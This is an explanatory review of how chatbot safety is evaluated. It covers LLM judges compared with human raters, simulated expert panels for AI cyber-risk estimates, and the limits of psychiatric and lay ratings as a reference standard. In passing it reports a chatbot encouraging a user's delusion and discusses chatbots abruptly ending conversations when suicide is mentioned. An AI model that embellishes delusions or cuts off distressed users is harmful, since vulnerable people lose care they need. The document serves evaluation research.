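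*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of chatbot replies to users with psychosis. The researchers turned 16 published case descriptions into user messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people and three models then answered seven yes-no questions about each of the 64 replies. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2.

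The judges did best on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, where Gemini matched the human labels perfectly. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion, with a kappa of only 0.34 even for a majority vote of the three models. This is a serious weakness because the study's most alarming example was a reply that encouraged a delusion. A user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from green shadows, and Llama suggested creating a protective barrier.

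The "human consensus" also came from two raters with no clinical training, whose kappa with each other was 0.80. Clinicians helped write the questions and guided the raters but did not label the replies themselves. The study therefore shows that a model can apply these questions much as careful lay readers do, but not whether psychiatrists would accept the labels.

### Matching the consensus without being more accurate

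GPT-4o's alpha of 0.81 with the consensus is not comparable to the clinicians' alpha of 0.77 with one another. A consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings because it contains fewer random errors.

Suppose three clinicians and a language model judge each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-no labels. Two clinicians will agree 82% of the time. The clinicians' majority label will be wrong 2.8% of the time, so the judge will match it on about 88% of items. The judge appears to outperform the clinicians although all four are equally accurate.

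A fairer test compares the judge, GPT-4o, with one clinician at a time. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater lowered alpha only from 0.77 to 0.76. GPT-4o was therefore about as consistent with the clinicians as another clinician would have been, though this doesn't show that it was more accurate than any of them.

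The first round of VERA-MH shows that simple agreement can be misleading. Belli and colleagues found that their early judge matched clinicians on 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the question, while clinicians matched one another on 36% to 48%. But this judge was lenient, giving "best practice" in 88% of its ratings. Clinicians used that label 46% of the time, so a program that always gave it, without reading the conversations, would have matched 46% of their ratings, while pairs of clinicians matched each other 43% of the time.

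### Judges that disagree, and juries

Judges built for the same purpose can have different ideas of harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents to draw on, and had three specialised safety models label the answers. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. The overall shares of flagged answers were fairly similar and hid large differences between types of harm:

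| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma checks text against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material. Its low rate for fraud may be due more to the scope of those policies than to poor detection.

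Researchers often combine several judges into a "jury" and take the majority vote, but this can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. In this study, the vote rarely flagged an answer for fraud unless Llama Guard and WildGuard both did, because ShieldGemma hardly ever flagged one. The vote also missed answers that Indira Saravanan and Fraser thought it probably should have caught, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. Other answers passed that were presented as educational but still gave the harmful details.

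The judges in the psychosis study's jury also seem to have shared errors. If the three had departed from the human labels independently, and "yes" and "no" had been equally common, their majority vote should have had a kappa of about 0.85 with those labels. It had 0.74, slightly below Gemini's 0.75. Under the same assumptions, the kappa between Gemini and Qwen would be roughly the product of their kappas with the human labels, 0.75 × 0.68, or 0.51. It was 0.70, so the two models evidently tended to depart from the human labels on the same items. They may have made the same mistakes, or they may both have been right about items that the two human raters got wrong.

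In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.87 with each other, higher than either model's alpha with the clinicians. Using judges from different companies is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Using a jury of models also doesn't settle what "safe" means. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across languages for answers to requests involving violence and other overt harms. It was about zero in every language for advice in regulated fields such as finance. A majority vote would still label each piece of such advice, but the label would depend heavily on which models were on the jury.

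In a small manual check of some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the model was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It rated one English answer safe despite a missing warning, but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because of the same omission. The check covered only one model, but the weakness is relevant to medical advice, where omissions caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

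### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz use language models for every role in a Delphi study. Each simulated expert gets a persona, which briefly describes a job, a background and a way of approaching problems. Their cybersecurity panel includes a malware specialist, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, but all five personas in a panel run on the same model.

The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern. Each panellist reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and main arguments without naming the panellists, who then revise their answers. The final estimate is usually the mean or median of the last round.

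Rerunning a language model costs little, so analysts can change one piece of evidence or the wording of a question and see how the estimate changes. This is harder with a human panel, which is difficult to reconvene and whose members will remember their earlier answers.

### Tests on answers that are already known

Nobody can observe the true probability of most harms that such a panel would estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on AI agents' known success rates in three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other results.

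The models don't seem to have simply remembered the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the results on one of the benchmarks, Cybench, without supplying any other data, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

The correlations still overstate what the panels can do. On one benchmark, BountyBench, agents fixed up to 90% of vulnerabilities but detected at most 12.5%, so anyone who knows only that detection is harder than fixing will get a fairly high correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation was about 0.71. The panels' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test also used a single round, so it could not show whether feedback improves the estimates.

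For rare harms, the main problem is the scale of the errors. An error of five percentage points is acceptable when the true rate is 40%, but when the true rate is one in 10,000, an estimate five points too high is about 500 times the true rate. A panel could do very well on these benchmarks and still be unable to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

Lorenz and Fritz describe their tests as conditions that any reliable method must meet, so failing one would rule a method out. Passing can't prove that the method's estimates of unobservable quantities are right. This also applies to their second test, which checks whether estimates respond to evidence. When they concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels lost most of their accuracy, as they should if their estimates respond to evidence.

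A simulated panel that responds to new evidence may still respond by the wrong amount. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz gave a GPT-5.1 panel a few years of newer measurements. These differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres of sea level per ice sheet, less than their margins of error. The panel's median estimate for 2300 under high warming nevertheless fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a change this large was justified.

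### Simulated panels compared with human ones

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot study of a single step in a cyberattack. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. But some of the agreement may come from the 25% baseline, which both the simulated and the human experts had been given.

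In a repeat of the larger ransomware study, the estimated probabilities were again close to the human ones, but the estimated counts were not. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI system in the study.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

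Two panels can differ more on the number of attackers, which has no upper limit, than on a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Both simulated panels mentioned similar obstacles to attackers, such as law enforcement, but inferred very different numbers from them.

Changing the model affected the answers more than changing the persona. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are more like one expert answering five times than like five experts, so their close agreement is a poor sign of certainty.

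Feedback can also lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. One question asked about the average ransom, and the background material stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount per paying victim, as intended. Four of the five panellists on each model instead started from about $165,000, the average across all victims. The fifth Opus panellist read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000, but after seeing the others' estimates, it called itself "an outlier on the high side" and moved down to $275,000. The fifth GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer and explained the discrepancy.

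After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The rewording took little effort, and the models' written reasoning helped to locate the fault. But the problem came to light because the simulated estimates were far lower than the human ones. An analyst without a human panel for comparison could easily have accepted the lower figure.

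### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used simulated experts because their nine models of cyberattacks needed thousands of estimates and the human panel had covered only the ransomware model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and asked for only one round of estimates, because a second round had not noticeably improved the results in early trials. One cybersecurity expert then reviewed all the figures for implausible values.

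Where the two panels overlapped, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the analyst multiplies the factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the expected damage would be about 37 times lower. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

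Murray and colleagues suspect that simulated experts systematically underestimate total risk. That may be true of Sonnet 4.5, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked Opus 4.1 about the same attack, it gave much higher counts than people did. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, so analysts can't correct it by multiplying every simulated estimate by the same factor.

The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. The simulated experts may have agreed for good reasons, but Murray and colleagues point out that the personas may have been too similar. Human experts' estimates of total risk became more spread out at the high end as AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems. The simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern of this kind.

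The simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower risk for a more capable AI even though the instructions said that it could do everything the less capable one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have given more weight to how relevant each benchmark task was to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates, so their consistency is not clear evidence of better judgement.

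In two of the nine attack models, the estimated risk was lower with current AI than with no AI at all. The simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is at least possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline's average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the language model expressed its uncertainty.

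Simulated experts can't make up for weak evidence either. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this work, one of the researchers says that relying on just two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the main limitation. Some human experts objected that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they were estimating, but a language model given the same task will still produce a number.

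### Checks before relying on a model

A team that wants to use an LLM judge should first have qualified people label responses from the system the judge will rate, including some ordinary traffic. For each type of harm, the team needs to know the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags. The team will also need both shares to correct the measured rate of harm. It should compare the judge with each rater separately, and with a program that always gives the most common label.

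The team can also test the judge by altering some of the responses. The verdict should stay the same when a response is reworded or translated, but change when an essential warning is deleted. If the team uses a jury, people should read some of the responses that every judge passed, since shared mistakes will be among them. The team should repeat all of these checks when the judge, its instructions or the chatbot changes. For example, none of the studies described here tested a GPT-6 model, so their results don't show whether a judge built on one is reliable.

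Analysts who simulate experts should use models from at least two developers and keep the first-round answers, because feedback makes a panel look more certain than it is. Asking each panellist to restate the quantity before estimating it might have exposed the confusion about ransoms. Analysts should also check that estimates never fall when the AI becomes strictly more capable.

The known quantities used for testing should be as rare as the harm in question, and analysts should score each answer by its ratio to the true value. An estimate of one in 1,000 for an event that happens once in 10,000 is ten times too high, even though the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Human experts should also answer at least a sample of the real questions, especially those about counts and losses, where the simulated panels differed most from people and from each other.

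## How far human judgement can serve as the reference standard

Researchers who test a language model against human raters usually treat the human answer as correct, but raters can agree with one another (reliability) without being right (validity). *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses, uses fever as an example. Doctors may agree perfectly about who has a fever, but they can't tell from the fever alone which patients have the same disease. Low reliability does rule out high validity where each response has one correct label, because two raters who label it differently can't both be right.

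In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers judged 150 chatbot answers about recurrent mouth ulcers and reached a kappa of 0.855 for safety. The paper warns that such figures measure consistency and don't establish validity.

### Two raters with the same blind spot

Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. Fifty are openly dangerous, and the other fifty encourage a user's delusion so gently that neither of two raters notices.

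| Type of response | Number | Both raters flag | One rater flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Gently harmful | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

Each rater flags 49 responses, and 48 of these are the same. Percent agreement is 99.98%, and both kappa and positive agreement are 0.98. But each rater's measured rate is 0.49%, about half the true rate of 1%. No agreement statistic can reveal this underestimate, because the raters give the gently harmful responses the same label as the harmless ones.

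A judge that flagged exactly the 100 harmful responses would appear to make 51 false flags when scored against either rater. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates calculated this way measure agreement with the annotator, not correctness. Analysts can correct these rates if they know the annotator's own error rates and if the judge and the annotator make mistakes independently. In the example, dividing 0.49% by the raters' true sensitivity of 49% would give the correct rate of 1%. But the raters' labels suggest a sensitivity of about 98%, so the analyst would need another source for the true figure.

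### How well psychiatrists agree

Psychiatry has faced this problem for decades because most of its diagnoses have no laboratory test. Before DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, came out in 2013, researchers at 11 academic centres had two clinicians interview the same patients on separate occasions. Jafari and colleagues cite these trials as finding kappas of 0.20 to 0.78, but three of the 23 adult and child diagnoses with adequate samples had kappas below 0.20, and the lowest was slightly below zero. The table gives some of the results for adults.

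| Diagnosis | Overall kappa | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.76, 0.18 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.42, 0.13 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | 0.19, −0.04 |

Clinicians at two sites used the same definition of bipolar I disorder and got kappas of 0.73 and 0.27, so a good written definition isn't enough to produce agreement. Some of the disagreement was over patients who had several problems at once. If one clinician diagnoses trauma, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse, and another thinks trauma explains all the symptoms, they will agree only about the trauma. Raters may have the same difficulty with a chatbot reply that has several related faults.

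The trials did not test whether the diagnoses were right. The two clinicians also conducted separate interviews, so a patient may have mentioned something to only one of them.

Diagnosing written cases is closer to rating AI outputs, because everyone reads the same words. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose fictional patients. Each doctor usually diagnosed two of the nine cases. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience agreed with one another no better than beginners did.

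Of the diagnoses, 66% matched a reference diagnosis that senior psychiatrists had settled by consensus. The share ranged from 94% for a case of bipolar disorder to 37% for one of schizophrenia. In three of the nine cases, fewer than half of the doctors chose the reference diagnosis. Either most of the doctors were wrong or the panel was, and asking more doctors wouldn't settle which. Boberg and colleagues describe the reference diagnoses as points of comparison, not definitive truth. The mistakes, if they were mistakes, also followed a pattern, with doctors often labelling schizophrenia as obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder.

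### Predictions that researchers could check

With suicide and self-harm, researchers can find out later whether a prediction was right. Jafari and colleagues write that clinical judgement of suicide risk performed only marginally better than chance, citing *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* by Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016). But that paper covers risk scales and statistical combinations of risk factors, not clinicians' unaided judgement, and the results were well above chance. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The description "only marginally better than chance" fits a meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, which examined risk factors one at a time. *Suicide risk assessment*, an overview of the field, notes that no therapist would rely on one or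 two isolated factors.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) found that the odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high among patients whom clinicians considered high-risk as among the rest (95% interval 2.1 to 10.9). This may somewhat overstate how well clinicians predicted suicide, because where a study used several levels of risk, Corke and colleagues chose the dividing line that gave the strongest result.

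Clinicians did worse at predicting self-harm, which is much more common than suicide. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) combined eight sets of predictions, 22,499 in all. Only 31% of the patients who went on to harm themselves had been rated high-risk, and 78% of the patients rated high-risk did not harm themselves. A high-risk rating raised the estimated probability of self-harm from 14.8% to 23%. Sensitivity varied from 12% to 85% across the eight sets, partly because clinicians and researchers used different thresholds for high risk. The 85% came from a study that counted medium risk as high, which put two thirds of all episodes in the high-risk group.

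Clinicians can therefore predict these outcomes better than chance, but not well enough to decide which patients need care. According to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, algorithms also fall short, putting more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm in the low-risk group. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* describes suicidal thoughts as extremely common among people referred to psychiatrists and only very weakly associated with suicide, so patients' reports of them don't reliably identify who is at risk either.

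### What carries over to judging a text

Raters won't necessarily be as bad at judging AI outputs as these results might suggest. A rater who checks whether a reply includes a crisis number, or explains how to make a weapon, can label it from the text alone, without predicting anything.

The evidence is more relevant when the label depends on what a user will do. In Woodford and colleagues' analysis, high-risk ratings multiplied the odds of self-harm by about 1.7. If a rater's flag did the same for a harm that follows one reply in 10,000, the probability of harm after a flagged reply would be only about 1.7 in 10,000, which is too low to tell which user was about to come to harm.

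But developers often need to compare models, and even weak predictions can help with that. In Large and colleagues' analysis, the high-risk group had about six times the suicide rate of the others, though most of its members did not die by suicide. If one kind of chatbot reply made serious harm six times as likely, a developer with a billion users would have good reason to prefer a model that gave fewer such replies.

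Judging what a reply causes is also a different task from judging who is at risk. A clinician can correctly predict that a patient will self-harm without knowing why, whereas a rater who calls a reply harmful is claiming that the user would have been better off with a different one. Records of suicide and self-harm show how well clinicians recognise people in danger, but not how well anyone judges the effects of a reply.

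### What raters cannot see

A rater usually doesn't know the user's age, medical history or home life, or whether anyone nearby can help. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists also worried about effects that appear much later. Telling someone that they are doing fine may comfort them today but delay their treatment for years. In the *Peer Review File* for a study of chatbot safety, one reviewer pointed out that some people who have had psychosis watch their moods so anxiously that the anxiety raises their risk of relapse. Playing down a symptom may help such a person but harm someone who is relapsing. By contrast, the reviewer thought it was wrong in any context to help plan a clinically risky action.

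Raters rarely learn what the user did next. A user who stops writing may have called a friend, gone to sleep or hurt themselves. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other is highly agitated, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

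Some harm may not appear in any single message. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks. The replies are polite and contain no dangerous information, but the person sleeps less each week, stops seeing friends and comes to think only the chatbot understands. A rater could read every message one at a time and correctly find that none breaks a rule. Morrin describes this kind of harm and notes that newer safety tests often last five turns, while harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks.

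Many tests are even narrower. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reproduces instructions for an LLM judge to score a single response "based only on the text provided". Reading whole conversations and running longer tests would help. Morrin cites a 40-turn OpenAI test in which the share of desirable answers from an older version of GPT-5 fell as the conversation grew. But even a rater who read six weeks of messages would not know how the user was sleeping unless the user mentioned it.

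### Other ways to check the labels

Researchers have several alternatives to treating one group of raters as correct.

| Alternative | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome follow-up | Users' consent, later interviews or health records, and a comparison group | Serious outcomes are rare and have many causes |
| Incident reports | A place to report cases and people to investigate them | Many cases go unreported, and nobody counts the users who were unharmed |
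| Planted items | Examples whose correct label is beyond doubt | They cover only the harms that their writers thought of |
| Panel consensus | Several qualified people and a clear definition | The panel may share a blind spot or disagree about values |
| Latent class model | Labels from several raters for the same items, usually at least three | It mistakes shared errors for accuracy unless it allows for them |

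Tracking what happens to users comes closest to measuring what people care about. If one in 10,000 users normally has a serious crisis within a year, and a certain kind of reply doubles that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to rule out other explanations, because people already in danger have more of the conversations in which a chatbot can give a dangerous reply.

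If a flag leads someone to offer help that prevents the harm, the flag will look like a mistake. Woodford and colleagues considered this problem for their patients. The most effective therapy in trials cut repeat self-harm by about ten percentage points, so even if every high-risk patient had received it, only about 32% would have harmed themselves again without it, instead of 22%. For chatbots, researchers could avoid the problem by having raters label conversations after the follow-up period, without telling them what had happened to the users.

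Studies that compare ratings of AI outputs with what later happened to users seem very scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found 14 studies of chatbots that support communication between doctors and patients. Eleven evaluated the chatbots' output, and evidence from people who used it was limited. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot that excluded people with suicidal thoughts and collected both safety alerts and symptom scores. About 8% of participants triggered an alert, but none needed an urgent phone call. With no serious cases, the pilot could not show whether alerts predict serious harm.

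*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used an LLM judge to score real health conversations from four countries. One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific fault in each of the 128 conversations that the judge had labelled high-risk. The scores measure risk and not harm that occurred, because the conversations don't show what the users did afterwards. The study gives a different reason, that the judge was a language model and not a clinician, but a clinician reading the same text could also have scored only risk.

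Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This would improve on news reports, but researchers would still need to know how many similar users came to no harm. Morrin also suggests measuring some effects sooner, by asking people after a chat how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how they slept that night. These measurements require far fewer people, though researchers would have to show that they predict serious harm.

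Planted items are the most direct way to test for a suspected blind spot. If the two raters in the example received 30 gently harmful replies and flagged none, the researchers could be 95% confident that the raters catch fewer than 10% of such replies. But someone must first think of this kind of harm and write convincing examples.

Testing an LLM judge on obvious examples can also make it look better than it is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), researchers tested a judge on conversations they had selected as clearly high-risk or low-risk. Given one of each, it would rank the high-risk one as worse 98% of the time. But its scores for ordinary simulated exchanges correlated at only 0.49 with clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another, so the researchers could not tell how much of the disagreement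 between the judge and the clinicians came from the judge's errors.

Panels can correct individual mistakes, but they don't always reach a consensus. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in conversations with adolescents, three clinicians rated 30 conversations in two rounds of calibration. Their alpha was 0.55, and some disagreements remained afterwards. The researchers attribute these to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies.

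### Estimating errors without a reference standard

Latent class models, such as the Dawid–Skene model, treat the true label as hidden ("latent") and estimate raters' accuracy from their labels alone. The Dawid–Skene model multiplies the individual raters' probabilities to find how probable a set of labels is for a harmful or a harmless response.

This is correct only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Among harmful responses, one rater's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false flags among harmless responses. The two raters with the blind spot don't meet this condition. Rater A misses 51 of the 100 harmful responses. If B's misses were independent of A's, B would miss about 26 of those 51, but B misses 50 of them.

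If a third rater had the same blind spot, the model would estimate a prevalence of about 0.5% and a sensitivity of about 98%, because it would count the 50 overlooked responses as harmless.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how much shared errors distort a latent class model's estimates. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, in 504 settings. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about nine percentage points, and sometimes by nearly 40, and it tended to underestimate how common the disease was. The usual checks identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other pair 50% to 65% of the time. The disease affected at least 20% of the simulated patients, so these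 checks would probably be even less reliable for a harm that occurs in one response in 10,000.

Shared errors are common among language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel of judges were wrong about the same 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the study's estimate.

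Analysts can use statistical models that allow errors to be correlated. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that analysts should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are likely to share errors. Among raters, these might be people who trained together or language models from the same developer. Allowing every pair to share errors usually leaves too many unknowns for the data to determine. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a simpler version for repeated labels from a single language model. This version still has to assume that the language model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones, and repeated labels from one model can't reveal a kind of harm that it always misses.

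### The dispute over "harmful"

All of these checks assume that a correct label exists. For some harms, people disagree about whether the correct label is the experts' judgement itself or a fact the experts are trying to predict.

The case for expert judgement is strongest when the harm depends on values. If careful, well-informed people agree that a reply was demeaning, or that a chatbot overstepped its role by giving an opinion on a user's marriage, there may be nothing further to discover, and no hospital record could settle the question. Psychiatry has worked partly this way since the 1970s, relying mainly on expert consensus to support the validity of its diagnoses, though research has increasingly added to that support. Safety tests often rely on expert consensus too. For example, Bentley and colleagues used clinicians' consensus as the standard for the VERA-MH judge.

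Jafari and colleagues agree that people construct the right answer in such cases instead of discovering it. But they regard averaging the experts' ratings as a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system will make and who will bear the risk. They also point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may disagree with psychiatrists. A consensus among psychiatrists shows what psychiatrists consider harmful, but someone still has to justify why their view should prevail.

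The opposing view is that harm consists of consequences, which experts can only predict. VERA-MH's label "high potential for harm" is itself worded as a prediction. Abrupt refusals show how such a prediction could be wrong. Many chatbots stop a conversation when a user mentions suicide, and a panel might well call that safe. Morrin compares it to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on therapy and crisis lines suggests that being cut off could make things worse, though nobody has shown this for a particular chatbot rule. If a trial did show it, most people would say that the panel had been wrong and that the refusals were harmful even before the experts changed their minds.

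Consequences can't settle every question about whether a reply is harmful. A reply that encourages suicide is a serious failure even if the user ignores it, so "harmful" often has to mean that a reply raises the risk of harm, whether or not any harm follows. Someone must also decide which consequences count. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking may prevent a crisis this month but make the person more dependent on it next year, and we can't determine from follow-up data how to weigh one against the other.

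For a physical harm such as self-harm or poisoning, the consequence view seems right, and experts' labels are best treated as forecasts that may prove wrong. For an insult or a breach of a professional role, a panel's considered judgement may be the best standard available. Many replies raise both kinds of question, which raters could answer separately. For example, a psychiatrist might first say whether a reassuring reply is likely to delay treatment and then whether a chatbot should accept that risk to comfort someone, though a follow-up study could test only the first answer.
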